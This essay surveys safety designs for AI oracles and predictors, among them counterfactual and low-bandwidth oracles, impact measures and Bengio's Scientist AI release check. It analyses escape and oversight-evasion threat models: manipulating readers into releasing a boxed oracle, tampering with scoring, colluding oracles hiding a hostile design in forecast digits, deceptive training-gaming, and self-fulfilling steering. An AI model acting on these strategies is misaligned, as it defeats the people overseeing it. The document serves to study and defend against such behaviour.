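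Arbital tentatively suggests comparing a plan's consequences with those of most ways of doing the same task, and penalising only consequences that are unusually large for that task. For example, nearly any method of painting a car pink lets the owner notice the colour, but very few fill the world with tiny machines.

For an oracle, this would mean comparing an answer with most other correct answers to the same question. Suppose there are ten equally accurate ways to describe a vaccine's risks. Nine leave about 70 per cent of readers willing to be vaccinated, and the tenth, which opens with a rare death, leaves 40 per cent. The measure would penalise an oracle for the difference if it picked the tenth. The message exemption would not detect this kind of steering, and a plain penalty with silence as its baseline might penalise the other nine just as heavily.

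But the result depends on how someone counts the possible answers. If a hundred possible answers opened with the rare death and only nine did not, the alarming answer would be typical. Typical consequences may also be the wrong standard. In Arbital's example, an AI has to shut down a nuclear plant, and people would want it to release as little radiation as possible, not the usual amount for a shutdown. The measure would likewise penalize an unusually clear medical explanation for helping more patients than most explanations do. And if someone asks how to make a dangerous virus, nearly every correct answer is disastrous, so a disastrous answer would count as typical.

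Arbital also suggests a more modest use for impact measures, in which people list the few large consequences they want and have the AI minimise the rest. Alternatively, the AI could report every large effect it predicts, and its operators could decide which to allow. An oracle would give this report before its answer, perhaps warning the researchers in the halting example that YES would transform energy production. However, the operators would be relying on the oracle's own predictions, and the warning would reveal part of the answer.

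A critic in a later debate about impact measures argued that it is hard for one measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. A reply in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* drops the first requirement, arguing that a measure can depend on values as long as building it is easier than teaching an AI human values in general. One method it cites, RLSP, infers what people care about from the state of their surroundings. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. This is promising for household robots, but it is harder to see how the state of a room could show which of two true explanations its owner would rather hear.

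Turner, who was then developing attainable utility preservation, wrote that he hoped to use it to build safe technical oracles that could help people solve specific alignment problems. The measure should discourage an oracle from improving itself or gathering resources, but not necessarily from giving a harmful answer. If an engineer builds a dangerous device from the oracle's instructions and the oracle's own abilities stay the same, the penalty is small. Turner didn't expect even a perfect measure to guarantee good outcomes in the long run, because someone would eventually set the permitted impact too high.

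The table shows the penalty each design would give to four kinds of answer. It assumes that the oracle does nothing apart from answering.

| Design | True and beneficial | True and disastrous | One of several true answers, picked for its effect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | High if the benefit is large | High | High only if the effect is large | Zero if silence is the baseline |
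| Message exemption | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Conditioning on success | Low if lucky advice has similar effects | High if lucky advice rarely does such harm | Low if lucky advice often has that effect | Not defined, because there is no success to compare |
| Two oracles with half an answer each | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero, but neither oracle gains by picking | Zero |
| Comparison with most correct answers | Low if the benefit is typical | Low if most correct answers are as bad | High if the effect is unusual | Not defined, because silence isn't a correct answer |

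Conditioning on success comes closest to letting good answers through while stopping disastrous ones, but it works only for questions where people can later recognise a success and where an ordinary adviser had some chance of achieving it. Many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence fail the second requirement. The two-oracle design is the only one in the table that removes the motive to pick answers for their effect. It does this without measuring the effect, by having each oracle reason as though nobody could use its half of the answer.

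## Oracles rewarded only when nobody reads the answer, and oracles with few possible answers

Impact measures require someone to work out how much an answer changes the world. Designers can avoid that calculation by making sure the oracle gains nothing from its answer's effects, or by giving it very few possible answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke propose one design for each approach. Their counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers that the designers fixed in advance, and people read whatever it chooses.

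For both designs, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the machine is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. Once released, it would receive the highest possible reward, so an ordinary reward-maximising oracle would print that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the box is otherwise secure, so the machine can escape only through its answer.

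### Scoring the answers nobody sees

The simplest precaution is to shut the oracle down, without a reward, before anyone reads its answer. The oracle would then gain nothing from manipulating people or from being right. The counterfactual oracle restores the reward for accuracy, but only for a few randomly chosen answers that nobody reads. Each answer has a small chance, say 1 in 100, of an "erasure", in which the machine hides the answer from everyone and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle receives zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

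The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

P(erasure) × E[S(F, o) given erasure]

The oracle can't change the first factor unless it can tamper with the draw, so it does best by maximising the second. Since S is proper, the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. Proper rules failed in the earlier examples because the forecast moved the outcome. That can't happen here, because nobody reads an erased answer, and so

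E(F given erasure and o) = E(F given erasure)

for every possible o. The best-scoring answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. A message that would persuade people to open the box earns nothing, because people see it only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

The draw itself has to be secure. Under the quadratic rule, −(F − o)², an erased answer scores zero at best, while an answer that people read always scores zero. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore do best by preventing every erasure.

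The design also works for questions about which of several things will happen. The oracle names an option and states its probability o. The automatic system then scores that probability with a rule built from an increasing convex function g, as described earlier. An honest probability has an expected score of g(o), so the oracle does best by naming the most likely option. If g(o) = o², an option with a probability of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.36, and one with a probability of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.09.

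### Whether the user wanted 6, 7.8 or 10.5

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a company's forecast, its profit is 60 per cent of the forecast plus 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received a company's identity, predicted the company's profit, and learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them.

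The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on the answers people read, because it was forecasting the profit each company would earn if nobody read the forecast. Once the network has learned those profits, every company whose forecast is read earns 1.3 times the forecast. By the experiment's formula, the mean squared error for the answers people read then settles at about 19.

For a company with an unread profit of 6, the possible announcements lead to these results:

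| Announcement | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual oracle announces 6. People read it, and the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that is still right after people read it is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

The right number depends on what the user needs it for. A lender assessing the company's strength without publicity needs 6. An investor who will own the shares after the forecast comes out needs 7.8, and could calculate it from the published 6 if they knew how the public reacts. But if the investor published 7.8, the profit would change again, to 8.88. The forecast of 10.5 is self-consistent, but it comes true only because publishing it raises the company's profit by 75 per cent. Someone who just wants to know which company will do best can use the counterfactual answers unadjusted, because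 multiplying every profit by 1.3 leaves the ranking unchanged.

Heitzig rejects counterfactual questions because somebody will read the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, he argues, the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong had conceded a similar point in *Contest*, a 2019 forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask either oracle. He wrote that a counterfactual answer might mean nothing real to its readers, since it is about a world they don't live in.

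Heitzig is right that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, but for some purposes people need to know about that world. Suppose a dam has a 30 per cent chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast, and engineers repair it whenever the forecast is above 10 per cent, which cuts the chance to 1 per cent. No self-consistent forecast exists, because any number above 10 per cent leads to repairs and any other number leaves the danger at 30 per cent. The counterfactual oracle answers 30 per cent, which is useful because it prompts the engineers to repair the dam, even though the forecast is then no longer true. Heitzig's founder, however, wants to know how her company will do once she and her investors have read the answer, and the counterfactual oracle doesn't tell her. Even so, Heitzig's own set-valued answer is built from a baseline close to the counterfactual one, the probability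 of success if the oracle declines to answer.

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a counterfactual answer is also easier to interpret. People know roughly what it means to ask what would have happened without the forecast, but they usually have no idea where a self-confirming forecast will lie unless they already understand the world very well. Armstrong also shows that the design doesn't need a reward. A system trained only to predict the next observation can receive a special signal whenever an erasure happens, and its operators then always ask for the prediction it would make given that signal. If they also ask for the prediction without the signal, the difference between the two indicates how much the forecast could influence events. For the company in the example, the predictions would be 6 and 10.5. But this comparison requires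 the operators to generate a self-confirming forecast, which they would be wise not to publish.

### Questions that a machine can score

The automatic system has to work out the right answer without human help, so the question must be precise, and its result must occur even when the answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the oracle has an incentive to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Operators must therefore commit to a trial before they know whether they will need it.

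*Contest* suggests ways around this limit. Suppose a funder must choose among a million research projects. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. This lets the oracle draw on the funder's later judgement without anyone defining good research. But if the oracle can earn a score only when the team it named is one of the two, it will do so in about two erasures in a million, or about once in 50 million questions at an erasure rate of 1 in 100. An oracle that already understood research might still answer well, but an oracle could hardly learn to do so from these scores.

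Training cases are scarce even for simpler questions. At the same erasure rate, an oracle must answer 50,000 questions to collect 500 scores, and a forecast about next year takes a year to score. A higher rate would speed up learning, but users would lose more answers. Operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest. They can also train the oracle beforehand on past events that it could not have influenced, and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Some participants in the forum discussions added that the learning process should skip the answers people read. Scoring every such answer zero doesn't change which policy is best, but a learning program could mistake the zeros for information about how good the answers were.

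### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, though they will be tempted to. In the company example, suppose two identical oracles back each other up, so that whenever one answer is erased, people read the other. Each oracle then learns from cases in which the public read the other oracle's forecast. If both announce o, the profit in those cases is 4.2 + 0.6o, and the best-scoring forecast is again 10.5, apart from a small correction for the rare cases when both answers are erased. The precaution therefore fails even though each oracle is still rewarded only when its own answer is erased.

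This arrangement can arise without anyone planning it. A commenter on a later forum post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the stock market. When one group's answer is erased, the other forecasts are still public, so each oracle learns from market outcomes that the others influenced. The groups could prevent this by using the same random draw to decide when to erase all their answers. But every group whose forecasts can move the market would have to agree to do so.

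Armstrong himself described a worse possibility, in which the oracles cooperate. Suppose that each of two oracles has an independent 1 per cent chance of having its answer erased. When the first oracle's answer is erased, there is a 99 per cent chance that people will read the second's. If the second's answer contained the design of an AI that, once built, would make the first oracle's forecast come true, the first oracle would get a perfect score. The first oracle could help the second in the same way. Helping would barely reduce an oracle's own reward, because the help matters only when people read its answer, and its reward is then zero. The design could be encoded in the last few digits of a forecast, where it would barely affect accuracy.

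Whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to start such an exchange, but Armstrong argues that a partner that can commit to its side of the deal could still get it to take part. He proposes an oracle that first works out what every other system would do if the oracle printed a fixed default message, and then picks its best answer assuming they will do that. Since the others then expect nothing from it, they have no deal to offer. He warns that another oracle might pretend to be committed to the manipulative message whatever happens, and that his oracle would have to recognise the pretence.

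One commenter thought the same failure could happen without any bargaining. One oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts harvests, each by simulating a world in which it is switched off. If the forecast share prices happen to encode a hostile program and people run it, the program takes control of farming and arranges the harvest so that the yields encode it too. The harvest oracle forecasts those yields correctly, and the same reasoning makes the share-price forecast correct. The two forecasts are self-consistent, even though neither oracle chose its forecast for its effect.

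### Supervised learning with a lottery

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of a familiar method. In supervised learning, a program compares a model's output with a known correct answer, or label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. An erasure allows the same kind of training, because the label comes from events that the output could not affect and a simple formula measures the difference. The training is "online" because it continues for as long as people use the oracle, which lets the oracle adapt as the world changes.

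Unlike ordinary training, the lottery selects the cases to be scored after the system has responded. Christiano had proposed it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* for systems that humans supervise, with people labeling a random subset of cases. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well in those and differently in the rest, so good performance in training should carry over to use.

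That guarantee is statistical, however. If an oracle gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 questions and the erasure rate is 1 in 100, the automatic system will check about one such answer in every million questions. It will check only the answer's accuracy, not what would have happened if somebody had read it.

Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe. One remaining problem is inner alignment, the possibility that training produces a model whose aim differs from the one the training rewards. In a comment on Dai's post, Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine and not from the truth itself, so a capable system might look for ways to interfere with the machine. Making the machine hard to hack only repeats the strategy of boxing. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in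 small steps, doesn't select for this behaviour, so the worry belongs under inner alignment. Dai then pointed out that a model aiming for a small real error and a model aiming for a small recorded error behave identically until one gets a chance to cheat, so nobody can distinguish them by their training scores.

The discussion also showed that rewarding one question at a time doesn't guarantee a system concerned with only one question. A commenter described a learning method that keeps a model unchanged after each success and scrambles it completely after each failure. No score depends on a later question, but a model lasts only if it keeps succeeding. In the long run, the method therefore favours models that arrange their own future successes. Participants agreed that gradient descent lacks this direct pressure, but one thought it might still produce such models, because a system that plans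 beyond the current question could be simpler to learn than one that doesn't.

An oracle with exactly the intended aim could still pass on somebody else's manipulation. One entrant in the *Contest* thread suggested promising that, after an erasure, you would wait a week and then write the most useful message you could to your past self. The oracle predicts that message, so in the ordinary case you can read it a week early. But the entrant warned that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message. The oracle would predict the text accurately, and people would read a message from a hostile AI before that AI existed. If people also used oracles during that week, the message could have come from even further in the future, passed back from one oracle to the next. After discussing this with another participant, the entrant suggested that after the erasure of a forecast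 covering N days, people should stop using oracles for N days. This prevents oracles from passing messages back to one another, but it doesn't help if the takeover happens within the period of a single forecast.

### Erasing the answer only in the oracle's model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a version in which users never lose an answer. The system learns a model of the real world from its records. It then makes a second model, identical except that people always see a blank screen, and looks for the answer that would best predict events there. Finally, it displays that answer on a real screen. If a is the answer and p is what happens in the edited model, the system chooses the a with the highest expected value of

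quality(a, p)

Since p comes from a world where everyone saw a blank screen, a does not affect p. The same reasoning applies to a real erasure, but here the erasure happens only in the calculation.

An oracle of this kind has to predict what would happen after a blank screen, which is hard to learn when nobody has ever seen one. Suppose it always announces a profit of 6 for the company in the earlier example, and the company always makes 7.8. These records fit both a company that would have made 6 without the forecast and a company that makes 7.8 whatever anyone says. Trying other announcements would reveal that announcing p leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6p, but not what happens when the oracle announces nothing. A forecast of zero leads to a profit of 4.2, while silence leads to 6.

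Holtman suggests using records of times when the oracle answered a different question. An answer about wheat prices tells people nothing about the company, so the company's actions that month show roughly what it does when people hear no forecast for it. This is a reasonable substitute if the questions are unrelated and people don't ask about companies mainly when something unusual is happening to them. Holtman interprets the real erasures in the original design as experiments that supply this evidence directly. A designer could combine the two methods by using a few real erasures to check the model. Holtman's version also shares the problem with backups, because the answers become harder to interpret and use if people in the edited model routinely respond to a blank screen by asking another oracle.

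### A short list of answers

People see every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. The designers restrict it to a list of answers they believe can't lead to the oracle's release. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general messages, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

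The list and the reward together define the question. If the list names n companies and the question is whose shares will do best this week, the reward could be

(n − r) / (n − 1)

where r is the position of the named company at the end of the week. The best performer is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The designers don't have to define success in advance. To choose a research project, for example, they can fund the oracle's choice alongside a random one and reward the oracle according to how much better they later judge its choice to be. That allows much vaguer questions than automatic scoring does, but it also brings back the risk of influencing the judges, who may favour a project because they know that the oracle picked it.

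The reward gives the oracle a reason to choose whichever listed answer will look best after people react to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone knows them, or "top answer preserving" questions, where the best answer on the list is the same whether the oracle prints nothing or people read what it prints.

The 26 companies show how a question can fail this test. Suppose the oracle is asked which company will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30 per cent. If nobody reads the answer, the company with a profit of 25 comes first. But if people read an answer naming the company that would have made 20, that company makes 26 and comes first. Any of the six companies that would have made from 20 to 25 would be a correct answer once named, and would earn the oracle the full reward. If being named added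 only 3 per cent, the second company would reach 24.72 and the original winner would still be the only correct answer.

Armstrong ran a simulation in which a short list of possible answers kept an oracle from cheating. The oracle had to predict a number between −5 and 5 that depended partly on the prediction itself. In a tiny region around 2.5, an answer would hack the set-up and earn a perfect score. An oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers never found this cheat and settled on −2 or −3. An oracle with 101 possible answers, spaced a tenth apart, found 2.5 and then chose it every time. Armstrong deliberately put the cheat between two whole numbers, so the simulation illustrates how a restriction can work but gives no evidence of how often real lists would exclude the dangerous answers.

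A short list of possible answers also offers little protection if one of them matters enough. In the *Contest* thread, a commenter imagined asking a low-bandwidth oracle to choose among several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI from emerging. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would recommend a different action. Every option might look harmless, and a one-word answer could be enough to steer people away from the action that would prevent the hostile AI.

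### Why two safe answers can make a dangerous one

A low-bandwidth oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it maximized reward across many answers, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using a separate oracle for each part of a question can create the same problem.

Suppose the designers have checked all 2⁵ = 32 possible 5-bit messages and are confident that each is safe. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. They have checked each oracle's 32 messages, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that people could read. For example, if each oracle names one of 32 household cleaning products, each product may be safe to use on its own. But if one oracle names bleach and the other names ammonia, mixing them will produce a poisonous gas.

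The oracles have a reason to find such a combination if their rewards depend on what happens after people have read both halves. If one of the 1,024 messages would lead to their release, each oracle does best by printing its half of that message, provided it expects the other to do the same. In the earlier design that split an answer between Alice and Bob, however, neither system could gain from a harmful combination, because each assumed that the other's half would be useless.

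Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to finish with the first oracle before starting the second. If people can check that the first 5 bits are correct, they can reward the first oracle, shut it down, and then ask the second for the rest. This would work for a safe with two dials if the first dial clicks at the right number, but not if the safe gives no sign until both numbers are right, because nobody could judge the first answer until the second had arrived. Many plans have the same problem, since people can't tell whether an early step was good until they have seen the steps that follow.

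## Predictors trained without regard to consequences

A counterfactual oracle can learn only if some of its answers are hidden from people, and a low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a preset list. Another approach is to train a predictor on a fixed record of past events, which its answers can't change, and then let people read whatever it predicts. Such a system might predict exactly how people will react to an answer without selecting the answer for that reaction.

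Historical training data don't settle what the system will do once people read its answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes point out that such data contain no case in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Several very different oracles can therefore fit the data equally well. In the earlier example, an event has a probability of 0.3 if the oracle stays silent and 0.2 + 0.6p if it announces p.

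| What the oracle has learned to do | What it announces |
|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if nobody read the answer | 0.3 |
| Find a forecast that is still right after people react | 0.5 |
| Give the forecast with the best expected score | 0 or 1 |
| Bring about easier questions in future | Whatever achieves that |

All four could have perfect training records. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They regard this as the ideal, but they doubt that it will arise by default and know of no way to train for it.

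They do see some reason to expect honest reporting instead of score-seeking. Both kinds of oracle have to estimate probabilities, but a score-seeker must also work out which report will score best. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report always scores best on the training data, so this extra calculation never improves the score. Unlike a score-seeker, an honest reporter would have no preference among several self-consistent forecasts, so something else would have to determine which one it gives.

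They worry more about oracles that optimize their performance over many questions. Such an oracle might favor easy questions. It might also seek as many questions as possible to raise its total accuracy, or avoid questions altogether to limit its total error.

Self-fulfilling forecasts may also be less harmful than they sound, because they come true only if readers act on them. If an oracle predicts that a plan will ruin the people who carry it out, those people will probably drop it. The forecasts that come true should therefore tend to look good to their readers. This doesn't hold in markets, where a forecast of falling prices gives each investor a reason to sell.

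### What might be inside a good predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask the same question about language models: what kind of mechanism could produce excellent predictions of text? They compare the possibilities by what they call a model's "camera", the process that turns events in the world into the data the model predicts. For a language model, the camera includes the people who write about an event, the program that collects their pages and the filter that selects some of them for training. Their candidates include:

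- a plain predictor, which has a fixed idea of its camera, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and outputs what the camera will probably show next
- a general inductor, which considers every process that might have produced its data and weights each by how likely it seems
- an agent that aims for low prediction error, either on each answer or over the long run
- a deceptive agent, which has some unrelated goal and predicts well during training only so that training will leave it in place.

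Hubinger and colleagues think deception is less likely in a system trained to predict than in one trained to satisfy human preferences. Their argument assumes that training favours simple mechanisms. Every candidate mechanism needs a detailed model of the world. Given that model, the goal of predicting the next word takes very little to specify, whereas human preferences take a great deal. A deceptive agent can avoid storing a description of those preferences by having a simple goal and working out what its trainers want when it needs to, but this saves much less when the system is trained to predict.

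The camera complicates this argument because a plain predictor has to contain some description of its camera, including how to treat unfamiliar cases, while a deceptive agent can work that out as it goes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the data as simply as possible.

Training on text also gives a model little reason to think about its own situation or to plan beyond the next word, and a deceptive agent needs to do both. But a model that predicts people well must contain machinery for long-term planning, because people plan. Later training on users' ratings could lead the model to use that machinery to choose its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after such training. They consider predictors the easiest case of inner alignment they know of, but would still want tools for inspecting a predictor's internals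 before relying on it.

Asking only about times before the model existed may still be unsafe, because the model has information about at least one later event, its own creation. It might treat its existence as a fixed fact and adjust every prediction to fit.

### From claims to probabilities

In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a design that restricts how developers train a predictor. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop it with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then gave a formal safety argument for the design's central part, the Predictor. The paper uses "disinterested" to mean that the Predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

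First, a program rewrites every source in the data as a set of true statements. It records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as something that a particular source said at a particular time. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim on its website in 2025.

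Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns to continue a text, the Predictor has to explain why the text exists. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed X, a helper program called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability. One fact can explain many claims by people who never met, so Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the main explanations. A user could then ask separately whether doctors would call a drug safe and whether it is safe, and the answers could differ.

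This depends on "X is true" acquiring its ordinary meaning in fields where nobody can observe the truth directly. It might instead come to mean something like "respectable sources accept X". The two meanings differ only where respectable sources are wrong, which is where the records help least. Bengio and colleagues treat the ordinary meaning as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by checking that answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations.

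The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior over possible explanations, with more weight on short ones, and updating on the whole dataset D:

P(y given x) = P₀(y given x and D)

Here P₀ is the prior, x is the context of the question and y is the statement in doubt. The prior and the data determine the answer, so it does not depend on anyone's wishes about the future. The answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so training adjusts a neural network to approximate it. On a hard question, the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor averages its answers over several proposals.

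In theory, this removes the underspecification. The training loss must be zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every permitted question, including hypothetical questions about the effects of its own answers. A score-seeking oracle would not meet that standard. But real training can cover only a sample of the questions, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the loss must achieve without supplying a finished loss. They also list requirements for rewriting the sources but provide no program to do it.

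### Keeping results out of training

In consequence-invariant training, nothing that results from releasing an answer affects what the Predictor learns. Training can therefore use only the gain from accuracy, not the gain from influence described earlier. Developers may not reward, rank or select a version because of what its answers led to or what they expect its answers to lead to. They also may not choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release, since a version can turn out more accurate by influencing events. They may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of an answer.

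Events that happen after a Predictor's release can be included as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. Each new Predictor would then learn from a world that earlier ones had influenced, but that alone gives no version an advantage for having caused those events. A version would gain such an advantage if a company kept the designs whose answers had pleased its customers. The rules forbid this too, but a business would find them hard to follow.

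Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider swaps of possible futures that change neither the past nor the prior's probabilities, like relabelling the sides of a fair coin before anyone tosses it. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A process that rewarded a Predictor for making heads come up would fail, because it would favour one of the two.

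In one example, a point starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If the Predictor announces a probability of moving right between 1/4 and 3/4, the point moves right with that probability. The Predictor could therefore steer the point to +10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the point was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be correct, so no test of accuracy would detect the steering. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't do this, because it must pull towards −10 as strongly as it pulls towards +10. It could still keep the point near 0, because pulling towards 0 treats left and right alike.

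This protection is weaker than it looks, because the design requires only the training to be invariant, and a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. If the starting networks have no bias, training could produce a Predictor that steers towards +10 or, with equal probability, one that steers towards −10. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They concede that the requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

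### Choosing which forecast to announce

Users don't interact with the Predictor directly. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, sends it questions and selects what to release, following written criteria that other people can audit.

When a forecast would affect the event, the scaffold queries the Predictor with hypotheticals, such as how likely a bank is to fail if the announced probability is 0.5. The Predictor treats the announcement as an intervention, a change made from outside, and not as evidence. An intervention can change its estimates of the future but not of the past. An oracle that treated its own announcement as evidence might instead infer from a forecast of failure that it had already seen signs of trouble. Heitzig adds that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its own reports.

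With the reaction function 0.2 + 0.6p, the Predictor would answer 0.5 for an announcement of 0.5 and 0.8 for an announcement of 1. It describes the whole reaction and gains nothing from any particular announcement. The scaffold then looks for a self-consistent forecast. If there are several, it can pick the one with the lowest predicted harm, so in the earlier bank example it would announce a 10 per cent chance of a run rather than 90 per cent. This choice steers the outcome, but it happens in code that anyone with access can inspect. Heitzig observes that the scaffold, rather than the Predictor, now has to choose among self-consistent answers, and offers his set-valued report as a way to settle the choice without discretion.

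If no self-consistent forecast exists, the scaffold can release one with a small gap between the forecast probability and the probability after the announcement. The earlier dam has a 30 per cent chance of failing, which falls to 1 per cent if engineers hear a forecast above 10 per cent and repair it. In whole percentages, announcing 11 per cent leaves the smallest gap, and the engineers repair the dam. If they instead repaired it only after a forecast above 25 per cent, a scaffold that only minimised the gap would announce 25 per cent. Nobody would repair the dam, so its risk would stay at 30 per cent, leaving a gap of 5 points. Announcing 26 per cent would lead to the repair but leave a gap of 25 points.

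### The release check

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a named harm H is in two cases, one in which it releases the answer and one in which it gives no prediction. It compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase = log-odds of H after the answer − log-odds of H after no prediction

A negative result counts as zero. If the increase is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose, the scaffold withholds the answer. With α = 0.5, the check would work like this:

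| Chance of harm with no prediction | Chance of harm with the answer | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |
| 30% | 1% | 0 | Release |

Because of the scale, the check is stricter about rare disasters than about harms that are already likely. It blocks an answer that doubles a tiny risk, but not one that raises a 50% risk to 60%.

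The release check resembles an impact measure with silence as its baseline, except that it measures one specified harm instead of change in general. In the earlier epidemic example, silence leaves a 0.5 chance that the epidemic continues. Naming treatment B reduces that chance to 0.1, so the scaffold releases the answer. Naming treatment A raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, an increase of 2.2 in log-odds, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The plain impact penalty was 0.4 for both answers. The check also doesn't favor the obscure version of "B", because both versions pass and nobody scores the Predictor on passing.

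The drawback is that the designers have to name the harm. If H is "the epidemic continues", the scaffold would release the message that ends the epidemic but destroys public trust in doctors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the check and their analysis. That is a good reply to the worry that the Predictor will learn to exploit the definition, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody named.

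The check also depends on the assumption that releasing no forecast is safe. It would allow the 25 per cent forecast for the dam, because the dam is no more likely to fail than if the scaffold had released nothing, even though engineers who heard a 30 per cent forecast would have repaired the dam. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Small increases can also add up. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds by just under 0.1, and the effects accumulated, a risk of 1 per cent would rise to about 60 per cent without any answer failing a threshold of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues therefore also set a limit for the whole period of use, and suggest dividing it among the answers. Developers would have to establish for each deployment whether the individual checks keep the total below that limit.

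### The safety theorem

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no hidden aims of its own, but real training stops short of that. The theorem is about the imperfect Predictors along the way. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it with the release check would raise the log-odds of H, compared with permanent silence, by more than the overall limit. It then sorts Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss and gives this bound, which holds at every step of training:

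probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

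The proof takes only a few lines because it applies the two limits within each band and adds up the results. The result therefore depends on C and R, and nobody can compute either directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. One of those conditions is that C and R are small, which the paper supports with plausibility arguments.

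The argument that R is small starts from harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

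But independence is doubtful in this kind of case. A Predictor that had never learned to recognise slow emotional manipulation might pass all 10,000 replies because of that one gap. If one Predictor in a thousand within some band had the gap, R would be at least one in a thousand, however many replies the harm required. In a technical appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors happen to lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

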